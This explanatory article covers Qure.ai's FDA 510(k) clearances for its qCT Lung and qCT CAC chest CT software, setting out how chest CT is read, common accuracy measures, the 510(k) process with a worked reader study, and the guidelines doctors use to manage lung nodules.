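# Qure.ai's FDA clearances for qCT Lung and qCT CAC

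## The announcement, the company and how chest CT is read

Qure.ai is a medical imaging company from Mumbai whose software reads X-rays and CT scans. On 30 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared two more of its programs, both for chest CT scans. qCT Lung finds and describes lung nodules, which are roughly round spots up to 30 mm across, usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. qCT CAC measures coronary artery calcium (CAC), which collects in the walls of the heart's arteries and is a sign of arterial disease. Each program has a 510(k) clearance, which is FDA permission to market a device that the agency judges substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

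*FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software for Lung Nodule and Coronary Artery* (Hall, 2026) reports that the news came on the second day of the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in Chicago, where Qure.ai was showing both products. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)* (Pennic, 2026) gives more detail. qCT Lung detects nodules from 4 to 30 mm, describes their texture, calcification and spiculation (spikes extending from the edge, a sign that cancer is more likely), and measures their diameter and volume. qCT CAC gives an overall calcium score, puts the patient in one of four risk groups and reports how much calcium lies in each of the main coronary arteries. By the company's count, its platform now has more than 40 FDA-cleared findings and is spreading across more than 20 health systems and 250 sites in the US.

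The summary line of Hall's article gives the nodule range as 4 to 30 centimetres. The unit should be millimetres, because 30 cm is about the height of an adult's lungs.

The announcement came on 30 November, so the FDA made its two decisions on or before that day. Neither trade report gives the decision dates or the 510(k) numbers under which the agency files its clearances, and web searches in early December 2026 did not find them. Such details normally become public. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists a number (K251610), the date the agency received the application (27 May 2025) and a decision date for qER-CTA, an earlier Qure.ai product. The FDA's letter clearing another earlier product, qCT LN Quant, is reproduced in *qCT LN Quant* (2024) by the consultancy Innolitics and dated 16 August 2024. The company published *Qure.ai launches FDA-cleared AI solution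 for advanced lung nodule quantification* (2024) six days later, to coincide with a conference of lung specialists. That one gap is weak evidence for the 2026 decision dates, since a company can delay an announcement until a big meeting.

In the full headline of its press release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), the company calls its platform "the Industry's Most Comprehensive AI for Chest Care". Neither trade report compares the platform with a competitor's.

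### The company

Prashant Warier and Pooja Rao founded Qure.ai in 2016 inside Fractal Analytics, a Mumbai company that sells AI services to large businesses. Warier is still chief executive of Qure.ai. According to Fractal's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Qure.ai was incorporated as a wholly owned subsidiary on 19 July 2016. Since April 2022, Fractal has treated Qure.ai as an associate, meaning a company it can influence but does not control. Fractal held 31.51% of Qure.ai's shares at the end of March 2026.

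Qure.ai's imaging products are grouped by type of scan. qXR reads chest X-rays. The qER programs read CT scans of the head. qER-Quant, for instance, helps doctors assess the severity of brain injuries, bleeding strokes and hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for qER-Quant*. The qCT programs read CT scans of the chest. Before November 2026, the American range already included qCT LN Quant, which measures lung nodules and tracks their growth between scans. Another product, qTrack, follows patients after a finding and does not read images. Its current American version checks findings against the patient's health record and helps clinicians arrange referrals.

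Much of the company's early work was in tuberculosis, which shows on chest X-rays and is most common where radiologists are scarce. Inc42, an Indian business news site, reported in an early profile that health centres in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan were using the X-ray software and that the company claimed to have reached more than 10,000 patients there. According to MIT Solve's *AI based Integrated Lung Health Screening*, Qure.ai built qBox for clinics with poor internet connections. It is a mini-PC that runs qXR on site, so images don't have to leave the building. The company's home page, *AI-Native Care Pathways*, now lists among its partners and customers the Global Fund, the Stop TB Partnership and the health ministries or tuberculosis programmes of Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Peru. It gives a total of more than 5,500 hospitals and clinics in 107 countries.

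Qure.ai earned only Rs 1.3 crore in India in the year to March 2025, compared with Rs 174 crore abroad, according to Entrackr, a news site that covers Indian start-ups (a crore is ten million rupees). Private hospitals in India have been slow to adopt AI, and Jani (2025), in *Qure.ai eyes govt healthcare tie-ups to scale up in India*, reported that Warier was looking to central and state governments for growth, especially in tuberculosis.

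Qure.ai's home page lists investors including the venture firms Lightspeed and MassMutual Ventures, the asset manager 360 ONE, the drug company MSD and Novo Holdings, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Lightspeed and 360 ONE led a $65 million round in 2024, according to *Qure.ai revenue soars 83% to Rs 141 Cr in FY24, slashes losses* (Manchanada, 2024). Warier said the company had raised a total of $125 million by May 2025, according to *Indian healthcare AI startup Qure.AI aiming for IPO in two years* (Reuters, 2025).

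Qure.ai has been growing at a loss. Revenue rose from Rs 77 crore to Rs 141 crore in the year to March 2024, while losses shrank. The next year, costs grew faster than revenue and the company lost Rs 90 crore. For the year to March 2026, Fractal reports Qure.ai's loss in two parts, Rs 69.2 crore that it includes in its own accounts and Rs 150.5 crore that it does not. The total is about Rs 220 crore, or roughly $25 million at that year's average exchange rate, more than double the previous year's loss. The comparison is rough because the two years' figures were derived differently, but the loss clearly grew.

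Warier told Reuters in May 2025 that he aimed for a profit in the next financial year, which would end in March 2027, and a stock market listing within two years. Fractal's shares began trading in India in February 2026. Qure.ai was still unlisted at the end of July, when Fractal's directors still described it as a private limited company in a report they signed. American hospitals are an obvious place for Qure.ai to seek the revenue it lacks, so the US clearances matter commercially beyond the two products.

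### How a chest CT is made and read

A CT (computed tomography) scanner is a ring with an X-ray tube on one side and a bank of detectors on the other. The ring spins while a table slides the patient through it, and the detectors record how much of the beam passes through the body from hundreds of angles. A computer calculates from those measurements how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs X-rays, then displays the chest as a stack of cross-sections called slices. Scanning the whole chest takes a few seconds, so the patient can keep the lungs still by holding one breath.

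Each block gets a number on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung, which is mostly air, is around −800, muscle is around 50, and calcium and bone range from about 100 to well over 1,000. No screen can show that whole range in greys the eye can tell apart, so the radiologist views one part of it at a time, which changes the display but not the data. On the lung setting, lung tissue is dark grey, nodules and blood vessels stand out in white, and the heart is a blank white shape. On the soft tissue setting, the lungs are black and the outline of the heart is visible, with any calcium showing as bright flecks along its arteries.

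This is why Warier can say that "a single chest CT informs both lung and heart care". The heart sits between the lungs, so a scan that covers the full height of the lungs also includes the whole heart, whatever the doctor ordered it for. Looking for heart disease on a scan ordered for a cough or a suspected tumour is an example of opportunistic screening. It exposes the patient to no extra radiation, but it takes the radiologist time, since measuring calcium by hand means picking out the deposits slice by slice. A radiologist answering a question about the lungs may note the calcium in a word or two, or not at all.

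Finding nodules is laborious in a different way. A scan covering 30 cm of chest in slices 1 mm thick produces 300 images. A nodule 4 mm across appears on about four of them, and on each one it looks much like a blood vessel cut end-on. The radiologist tells the two apart by scrolling up and down through the stack: a vessel continues into the next slices and branches, whereas a nodule gets larger and then disappears within a few slices. If the slices are 5 mm thick, the same nodule may fall inside a single slice, where the computer averages it with the air around it, and it fades or vanishes. Software that works well on thin slices may do worse on thick ones, so it helps to check which kind a maker used in its tests.

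### Gated and ungated scans

Patients can hold their breath during a chest scan, but their hearts keep beating. The ring of a modern scanner takes roughly a quarter to half a second to rotate, and a resting heart completes about half a beat in half a second. The coronary arteries therefore move while an ordinary chest scan is recording them. This motion can make a small, dense calcium deposit look larger and fainter, or so faint that it no longer counts as calcium.

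A gated scan avoids most of this. Electrodes on the skin record the heartbeat as an electrocardiogram (ECG), and the scanner uses only the data from the part of each beat when the heart is nearly at rest. Dedicated calcium scans are normally gated, but routine chest scans normally are not, because examining the lungs doesn't require a still heart.

Ungated scans have attracted software companies because they are far more common than gated ones. When the Israeli firm Zebra Medical Vision won clearance for an early calcium program, HealthCCSng, it promoted the program's ability to use the ungated scans that doctors already commonly order, according to AuntMinnie's *Zebra Medical wins FDA nod for CAC analysis software*. Until then, clinicians had usually measured calcium on gated scans, which involve more radiation. Among later programs, ClearRead CT CAC accepts ungated chest scans with slices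 up to 3 mm thick, according to the device summary in Innolitics' *ClearRead CT CAC*. A program from BunkerHill Health accepts gated heart scans of patients aged 30 and over, according to Innolitics' *CAC (gated) Algorithm* (2024). Both take only scans made without contrast, the iodine dye that makes blood show up brightly, because dye inside an artery is easy to confuse with calcium in its wall.

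Qure.ai's announcement covers both kinds of scan. Pennic writes that qCT CAC works on dedicated cardiac scans and on routine chest CTs. That claim is broader than the one made for either of those two programs. It needs evidence for each kind of scan, because a good result on gated scans, where the arteries are sharp, does not show that the program does as well on blurred ones.

### Four measures of accuracy

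Most of the evidence on software like this comes as one of four figures. An invented example will do for all of them. Suppose that a program reads 1,000 scans, that 100 of them show a certain disease and 900 do not, and that the results come out like this:

| | Program flags the scan | Program does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
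| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that the program flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free scans that it does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95%.

Positive predictive value is the likelihood that a flagged scan shows the disease, which is what a doctor looking at that scan needs to know. The program flagged 135 scans and was right about 90 of them, a positive predictive value of 67%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, this figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If there had been only 10 diseased scans instead of 100, the same program would have flagged 9 of them along with the same 45 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value would have been 17%. Studies of such software often deliberately collect many diseased scans, so the positive predictive values they report will be higher than the product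 achieves on ordinary patients.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes how a program performs across all possible cut-off scores. Programs of this type usually give each scan a score and flag the ones above a cut-off, which the maker can change. With a lower cut-off, the program in the example might flag 97 of the 100 diseased scans but also 180 of the 900 healthy ones, which would raise sensitivity to 97% and lower specificity to 80%. Plotting sensitivity against the rate of false alarms for every possible cut-off produces a curve, and the AUC is the area beneath it. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

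The AUC is also the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 (about what the two cut-offs above imply) means that the program ranks 85,500 of them correctly. The AUC doesn't show where the maker has set the cut-off in the product that hospitals buy, so two programs with the same AUC can differ widely in how many cancers they miss and how many false alarms they raise.

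All four figures also depend on who decided which scans were diseased. For lung nodules, this is often a panel of radiologists looking at the same images, in which case a sensitivity of 90% means that the program found 90% of what the panel found. Determining whether those nodules were cancer takes a biopsy or years of follow-up. Because one patient can have several nodules, studies may also count nodules instead of scans and report false alarms as an average per scan. A 90% sensitivity per nodule therefore measures something different from a 90% sensitivity per scan.

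## What a 510(k) clearance permits and what it shows

A 510(k) clearance lets a company sell a device in the US for the uses the FDA has reviewed. The company must still follow the rules that apply to every device, such as registering with the agency, meeting manufacturing standards and reporting injuries. It may not present the clearance as an official approval, because the FDA counts that as misbranding. How much a clearance shows about a program's accuracy depends on which device the FDA compared the program with and which tests the company had to run.

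### How the FDA judges equivalence

A Federal Register notice (2026) defines the FDA's three classes of devices. General rules are enough to keep class I devices reasonably safe and effective. Class II devices, which include nearly all radiology AI, also need special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device, such as particular tests or warnings. A device belongs in class III if the FDA doesn't know enough to rely on those controls and the device sustains life, is very important to health or could pose an unreasonable risk.

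Most class II devices need a 510(k). The steps below follow the flowchart in the FDA's 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) reprints this flowchart in its *510k Decision Making Flowchart*.

1. The company names a predicate, the device already on the market with which the FDA will compare the new one. The predicate can't be a device that itself requires premarket approval.
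2. Reviewers decide whether the two devices have the same intended use, which is their general purpose. If not, the new device fails.
3. Reviewers compare the technology. If it is the same, the devices are substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, reviewers ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the new device fails.
5. If they don't, reviewers check that the company's test methods are acceptable and that the results show the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate.

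A device's indications for use are the FDA-reviewed statement of what it does, for which patients and for which users. Intended use is broader, so two devices can have different indications and still pass the second step.

### Approval, De Novo classification and breakthrough designation

Premarket approval is the route for class III devices. The company has to show, usually with clinical trials, that its device is safe and effective, and equivalence to an older product is not enough.

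A new type of device with no predicate automatically falls into class III, however low its risk. The company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place the device in class I or II instead, and if the agency agrees, later companies can use that device as a predicate. Caption Health filed one for software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA received the request in September 2022 and granted it in February 2023, but did not write the new device type into federal regulations until June 2026, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026). Such delays are common. On the day of Qure.ai's announcement, the FDA issued a similar order for software that predicts how tissue responds to ablation, which it had classified in December 2023, according to The Priority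 Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

Breakthrough designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review if its device might treat or diagnose a serious condition better than existing ones. Two makers of software that drafts radiology reports received the designation in 2026. Imaging Technology News reported Aidoc's in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and Harrison.ai announced its own in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Each company still needs the FDA's authorization before it can market the designated product.

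### Four functions and their evidence

Most radiology software does one of four jobs, and the FDA regulates each separately. The numbers in the table refer to title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Function | What the software does | Regulation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves suspected urgent scans up the reading queue | 892.2080 | It flags the right scans quickly enough to help |
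| Computer-aided detection (CADe) | Marks suspicious places for a clinician to check | 892.2070 | Clinicians read better with it than without it |
| Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) | Characterizes a suspicious place, such as a possible cancer | 892.2060 | Clinicians judge such places better with it |
| Quantification | Measures something, such as a volume or a calcium score | Usually 892.2050; 892.2055 for some newer products | Its measurements agree with a trusted reference |

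Another regulation, 892.2090, covers programs that combine detection with diagnosis.

One neural network could in principle raise an alert for a lung nodule, draw a box around it, estimate the chance that it is cancer and calculate its volume. The evidence a company must provide depends on which of these uses it claims. A maker of triage software doesn't have to show that doctors find more disease with it, since doctors will read every scan anyway and the software only changes the order. The FDA cleared Qure.ai's qER-CTA as triage software. The company's qXR-LN is a CADe program that acts as a second reader, marking possible nodules of 6 to 30 mm on chest X-rays for a physician to consider, according to its FDA clearance document.

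The regulation for CADe software requires test results showing that the software improves readers' performance. The June 2026 order does not require this for quantification software. Makers must instead test the software on data they did not use in development, with enough patients from important subgroups, and report measures such as the average error or the spread of disagreement with the reference.

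Trade reports describe qCT CAC as a tool that measures and qCT Lung as one that both finds and measures, so the evidence behind the two November clearances is probably quite different.

### A worked case: qXR-Detect

One program with 510(k) clearance, Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, analyzes chest X-rays of adults, marks suspicious regions and sorts them into six categories. Emergency physicians, family doctors and radiologists can use it while they read the X-ray. Qure.ai dated its submission 24 June 2025, and the FDA (2026) cleared the program on 16 January 2026 under the number K251934.

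The predicate was Chest-CAD, a CADe program from the American company Imagen Technologies. Both programs use deep learning to mark and categorize suspicious regions on adult chest X-rays, and physicians use them as they read the images. Despite these similarities, the CADe regulation required Qure.ai to test its own product.

Qure.ai first tested the software alone, mostly on X-rays from 40 US states. Three people outlined the suspicious regions, and an X-ray counted as positive for a category if it had at least one outline in that category. The AUC ranged from 0.879 for bone to 0.958 for hardware (objects such as tubes and pacemakers). Qure.ai's public summary omits the number of X-rays in this test and how the annotators settled disagreements.

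The company then ran a reader study, in which clinicians read the same scans with and without the software. Eighteen readers each read 301 X-rays twice, for a total of 10,836 readings. In the first session, they had the software's help for some blocks of X-rays and not for others. At least 28 days later, they read all the X-rays again with the conditions swapped. The gap gave them time to forget the images, and the swap kept practice from favouring one condition. Because every reader read every X-ray both ways, better readers or easier images in one condition can't explain a difference between the two.

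The main measure was the wAFROC (weighted alternative free-response receiver operating characteristic) score. In a wAFROC study, readers mark each suspicious place and rate their confidence in it, and a mark counts as correct only if it is in the right place. With an ordinary AUC, an X-ray can count as correctly flagged even if the patient's tumour is in the left lung and the reader marks a harmless shadow in the right one.

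The score is roughly the chance that a reader rates a real abnormality higher than the most suspicious false mark on a normal X-ray. A missed abnormality ranks below any mark, and ties count as half. A perfect reader scores 1, and one who marks nothing scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The weighting gives each abnormal X-ray the same influence, however many abnormalities it contains.

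| Category | Software alone, AUC | Readers without software, wAFROC | Readers with software, wAFROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.893 | 0.727 | 0.791 |
| Pleura (lining of the lungs) | 0.950 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| Heart and centre of the chest | 0.891 | 0.686 | 0.777 |
| Bone | 0.879 | 0.712 | 0.813 |
| Hardware | 0.958 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Other | 0.915 | 0.798 | 0.833 |
| Overall | not reported | 0.689 | 0.751 |

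The overall rise from 0.689 to 0.751 means a real abnormality ranked above a false mark in about six more of every 100 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.032 to 0.090, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Seventeen of the 18 readers improved. Scores rose most for bone and hardly changed for hardware, perhaps because doctors seldom need help seeing a pacemaker.

Sensitivity rose from 0.890 in unaided reading to 0.934 in aided reading, and specificity rose from 0.556 to 0.622. A detection program can easily raise sensitivity by prompting readers to flag more of everything, so it is reassuring that specificity did not fall. False marks also dropped, from 0.42 per X-ray to 0.33. The specificity figures are imprecise, with intervals of 0.430 to 0.681 for unaided reading and 0.507 to 0.737 for aided reading.

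Qure.ai's summary contains a small error in the main result. The text gives the upper confidence limit of the aided wAFROC score as 0.829, which is the limit for the lung category alone. The company's table gives 0.798, which fits the rest of the interval.

### What the reader study leaves open

The low specificity suggests that the test was very different from ordinary work. If the figures are rates per X-ray, unaided readers flagged 44 of every 100 normal images. Doctors who did that in a hospital would overwhelm it with follow-up tests. Readers in an experiment tend to flag more because they usually know that the organizers have collected many abnormal cases, and a false alarm has no consequences for them.

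The same rates would give a poor positive predictive value in a clinic. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, unaided readers would flag 89 of those and 400 normal ones, so 18% of their flags would be correct. With the software, they would flag 93 abnormal X-rays and 340 normal ones, so just over 21% would be correct. Real doctors would probably start with far fewer false alarms, and the study can't show how much the software would help them.

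The results also average three kinds of doctor, and the summary gives no breakdown by specialty. A family doctor who seldom reads X-rays could gain a lot while an experienced chest radiologist gains almost nothing. The summary doesn't report reading times either, so a hospital can't tell from it whether the software would save work or add to it. The study shows that these readers located abnormalities better on these images. It doesn't show whether patients would have been treated differently, and Qure.ai did not have to show that to get its clearance.

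### Changing the software after clearance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k), but a predetermined change control plan allows exceptions. In the plan, the company describes which changes it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA clears the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without submitting another 510(k).

The plan for qXR-Detect covers two changes. Qure.ai may retrain the network on new X-rays, and it may replace the network's encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. The cleared version uses a convolutional network, which starts with small neighbourhoods of the image and gradually combines them. The replacement would be a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and can relate each patch to all the others from the start, so it may be better at using the whole chest as context.

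Any new version must keep the same outputs, indications and workflow. Qure.ai must test it against the original version, using preset criteria, and show that performance has not worsened in any of the six categories. The company then locks the new version, so the software does not learn continuously from the hospitals that use it, and tells users about the change. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new 510(k).

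The plan spares Qure.ai months of waiting and could get a better program to hospitals sooner. It also makes the published evidence less applicable to the updated product. The tests listed for the new encoder measure the software alone, through its AUC, sensitivity, specificity and subgroup results, and the summary lists no second reader study. A hospital could be running a transformer under a clearance whose reader study used a convolutional network. A program that is more accurate by itself will usually help readers more, but it may make new kinds of mistakes that readers are less able to catch. The public summary also omits the numerical pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

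In its announcement of the clearance, *Qure.ai Nets Six New Indications Cleared by the FDA*, Qure.ai said that qXR-Detect was the only cleared chest X-ray CADe device with such a plan. The FDA's entry for qER-CTA shows that the device has none.

### A chain of predicates

Each new device only has to be equivalent to an earlier one, so small differences can add up to a large one over successive clearances. qXR-Detect is a good test of how much this matters because its chain of earlier devices goes back only two steps.

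The history begins with RapidScreen RS-2000, which the FDA approved in July 2001 through premarket approval. RapidScreen marked possible lung nodules of 9 to 30 mm on digitized X-ray films, and physicians could use it only after reading the film themselves. In a note for consumers, the FDA (2001) said that the system worked in men over 45 whose smoking put them at higher risk of lung cancer, that it had not been evaluated in other groups, and that it was of little value for patients at low risk.

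In January 2020 the FDA moved this type of software from class III to class II, which allowed RapidScreen to serve as a predicate. Imagen used it as the predicate for Chest-CAD the next year. Chest-CAD marks eight categories of abnormality, including those of bone and soft tissue, on digital X-rays of any adult, and physicians can use it during their first reading. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *Chest-CAD*, Imagen argued that these differences from RapidScreen did not create a new intended use, because both programs help physicians by marking regions on chest X-rays. The FDA accepted the comparison, and Chest-CAD then became the predicate for qXR-Detect.

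Two clearances thus led from a program that finds nodules on films to one that covers the whole chest and may soon run on a different kind of network. Whether the three products share an intended use depends on how broadly the FDA defines it. "Marking suspicious places on chest X-rays" describes all of them, while "marking possible early lung cancers after a physician has read the film" describes only RapidScreen.

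Critics say the 510(k) process lets companies rely on an older device's safety record when they should be producing new clinical evidence. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs professionals, cites metal-on-metal hip implants as an example, saying that a failure to appreciate how new versions differed from earlier ones had disastrous effects on patients.

The FDA responds that it has tightened the process. In a webinar, it described more than a decade of work on the 510(k) program, including the 2014 guidance, and it has since issued draft guidance on when a company needs clinical data to show equivalence. The special controls for CADe software also require proof that the software helps readers, so neither Imagen nor Qure.ai could rely on RapidScreen's results. Imagen had 24 readers read 238 cases, and their AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.894 with Chest-CAD's help.

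This makes the chain much less worrying for CADe software than it was for hip implants. A new program has to improve on unaided reading, but neither summary describes a head-to-head test against the predicate. In Qure.ai's study the readers' AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.872, less than half of Chest-CAD's gain. Chest-CAD also did better when each company tested its software without readers, with an AUC of 0.967 for the lungs against 0.893 for qXR-Detect. The companies used different X-rays and readers, so these figures don't prove that qXR-Detect is worse. They do show that a buyer can't take "substantially equivalent", which is a legal conclusion, to mean that two products perform equally well.

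### FDA policy on radiology AI in 2025 and 2026

The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) process in 2025, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. That October, Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to let many future products skip the process. The FDA published the petition in the Federal Register in December as *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025).

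The proposal covered triage, CADe, CADx and combined detection and diagnosis software. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with at least one clearance under any of the three detection and diagnosis regulations could have sold new products under all three without another 510(k) if it trained users and monitored the software after sale. Qure.ai already had a CADe clearance for qXR-LN, so it might have been able to sell a nodule detector for CT without FDA review.

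Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small updates, and that prospective clinical trials of such software were still scarce. The American College of Radiology was more open to the exemption but wanted tighter limits on which companies and devices could qualify, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

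The FDA refused Harrison.ai's petition on 1 April 2026, a little over five months after the company filed it, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. Harrison.ai had assumed that a company with one clearance knows how to develop the next product safely. The agency replied that it had reviewed all the 510(k)s it cleared over several years under one product code for such software. It had put every one on hold at some point, each partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from companies with an earlier authorization. This is also the best evidence that the FDA's review does more than compare product descriptions.

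Harrison.ai also said in its petition that radiologists would notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor often can't know at the time whether the software is right. When a program marks a spot on a mammogram, it may take a biopsy to find out. The agency added that experience with one function does not fully carry over to another, because testing whether software can find a lesion takes different methods from testing how well it scores a lesion the user has already pointed out. It recommended change control plans as a way to achieve some of what the company wanted.

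In February 2026 the FDA proposed to drop the 510(k) requirement for simpler devices such as blood pressure cuffs and porcelain teeth. The proposal includes electronic stethoscopes, but only those without algorithms or diagnostic outputs. In January the FDA had revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, some of which the law exempts from device rules. The ACR reports that software that analyzes medical images to make diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight.

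Other changes have been more gradual. The FDA added combined detection and diagnosis software to its regulations through the order *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software*. In June 2026, it also added quantification software with a change control plan. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities.

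*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 DeepHealth announced an ordinary 510(k) clearance for a chest X-ray CADe program built on a foundation model, a large network that developers train broadly and then adapt to particular tasks. Software that writes free text is harder to fit into the existing categories, because its possible errors are much more varied than a misplaced box or a wrong measurement. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative products before and after they go on sale, and proposed judging their risk by how independently they act and how serious a mistake would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warned that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products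 and discourage investment.

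## qCT Lung: finding, describing and measuring lung nodules

qCT Lung does a job that Qure.ai's earlier CT program for lung nodules left to the doctor. Users of qCT LN Quant have to find a nodule and mark it before the software can measure it, whereas qCT Lung searches the scan itself for nodules of 4 to 30 mm. The intended users are radiologists and pulmonologists (lung specialists), according to Pennic.

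The FDA usually publishes a summary of the tests behind a 510(k) clearance, but web searches in early December 2026 found none for qCT Lung. For now, the summaries for qCT LN Quant and competing programs are the best guide to qCT Lung's likely accuracy.

### How each feature relates to cancer risk

Size matters most on a first scan. Fewer than 1 in 100 nodules under 6 mm turn out to be cancer, and the risk rises steeply above that size. qCT Lung's range stops at 30 mm because radiologists call anything larger a mass and presume it is cancer until tests show otherwise. A 30 mm nodule has more than 400 times the volume of a 4 mm one, so a single sensitivity figure for the whole range could be high even if the software misses many of the smallest nodules.

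Texture describes how dense the nodule looks. A solid nodule hides the blood vessels that run through it. A ground-glass nodule is a faint haze with the vessels still visible inside, and a part-solid nodule has a dense core within such a haze. Many ground-glass nodules are patches of inflammation that clear up within months. Those that persist may be cancer, usually a slow-growing kind. Part-solid nodules that persist are more worrying, and the size of the solid part roughly indicates how much of the tumour has begun to invade nearby tissue.

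Spiculation often means that a tumour is growing into the surrounding lung or pulling on it. Scars and some infections can produce the same spikes, so spiculation raises the probability of cancer but does not confirm it.

Calcification can be reassuring, depending on its pattern. A nodule with calcium throughout, at its centre, in rings or in popcorn-like clumps is almost always harmless, and is often the remains of an old infection. Off-centre or scattered specks do not rule out cancer. Neither trade report says whether qCT Lung identifies the pattern or only reports that calcium is present. A doctor could not safely dismiss a nodule knowing only that it contains calcium.

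### How doctors use the features

Doctors in the US commonly use one of three tools to turn these features into a decision. The Fleischner Society's 2017 guidelines cover nodules found by chance in adults aged 35 and over who have no known cancer or immune problem. Lung-RADS, from the American College of Radiology, covers lung cancer screening scans. The Brock model estimates the probability that a nodule found on a first screening scan is cancer.

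For a single solid nodule on a first scan, the two sets of guidelines recommend the following.

| Diameter | Fleischner (found by chance) | Lung-RADS (found in screening) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 mm | No routine follow-up for low-risk patients; optional CT at 12 months for high-risk patients | Next yearly scan |
| 6 mm to under 8 mm | CT at 6 to 12 months, with a later scan for high-risk patients and sometimes for others | CT at 6 months |
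| Over 8 mm | Consider CT at 3 months, a PET-CT scan or a biopsy | CT at 3 months; from 15 mm, prompt further tests |

A nodule of exactly 8 mm belongs to Fleischner's middle group but to the higher Lung-RADS group.

A nodule's texture can change the follow-up plan as much as its size does. Under Lung-RADS, a patient whose first screening scan shows a 10 mm nodule returns in three months if the nodule is solid, six months if it is part-solid with a 5 mm solid core, and a year if it is pure ground glass. If a program measures the nodule correctly but gets its texture wrong, the patient could return up to nine months too early or too late.

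Under Lung-RADS, a radiologist can move a nodule that already needs early follow-up into a more suspicious category if it is spiculated, and a nodule with a harmless calcium pattern counts as a negative result. The Fleischner guidelines include spiculation among the signs that put a patient at high risk.

The Brock model estimates the probability that a nodule is cancerous instead of assigning it a category. Annette McWilliams and colleagues published it in 2013, using data from Canadian screening studies. It combines the patient's age, sex, family history of lung cancer and emphysema with the nodule's size, texture and location, the number of nodules, and whether the nodule is spiculated. Each item adds to or subtracts from a score x, and the probability of cancer is 1 / (1 + e^−x). For a 62-year-old woman with one smooth, solid, 8 mm nodule in an upper lobe, no emphysema and no family history,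 x is about −2.79 and the probability is 5.8%. If the nodule is spiculated, x rises by 0.77 and the probability rises to 11.8%.

qCT LN Quant has calculators for all three tools. Its Brock calculator fills in the diameter and leaves the clinician to enter the rest, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. qCT Lung's outputs would cover more of the entries, since it also reports texture and spiculation, but neither trade report says that the new program includes such calculators.

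### How nodule software works

Programs that find nodules usually work in stages, though some combine several stages in one neural network. The software first rescales the scan so that its voxels, the small blocks that make up the image, have a standard size, and identifies the lungs so it can ignore everything else.

A detection network then searches the lungs for anything that might be a nodule. Developers set this stage to miss as few nodules as possible, because later stages can't recover one that it misses. As a result, the list of candidates is long and includes vessels, scars and folds in the lining of the lungs.

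A second network then reduces false positives by examining a small cube of the scan around each candidate. A vessel runs out through the sides of the cube, whereas a nodule ends inside it. Radiologists get the same clue from scrolling through a scan. The network scores each candidate, and the program shows only those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can catch more nodules but also produce more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure for this kind of software means little without the number of false alarms per scan.

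The software then segments the nodule by identifying which voxels belong to it. The nodule's volume is the number of those voxels multiplied by the volume of each. If a voxel measures 0.7 by 0.7 by 1 mm, an 8 mm nodule contains about 550 voxels and a 4 mm nodule only about 70. Small nodules are hard to measure because a large share of their voxels lie on the edge, where nodule and air mix. An outline that is 0.35 mm too wide on every side overstates the volume of a 20 mm nodule by 11%, an 8 mm nodule by 29% and a 4 mm nodule by 62%. A nodule that touches a vessel or the chest wall is also hard to measure, because the software has to find the boundary between them.

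The last stage is classification. A network learns to classify texture or spiculation from examples labelled by radiologists, who often disagree about whether an edge is spiculated. To estimate the risk of cancer, it must be trained on nodules whose final diagnosis is known. These are much scarcer, which may be one reason many programs describe nodules but don't estimate their cancer risk.

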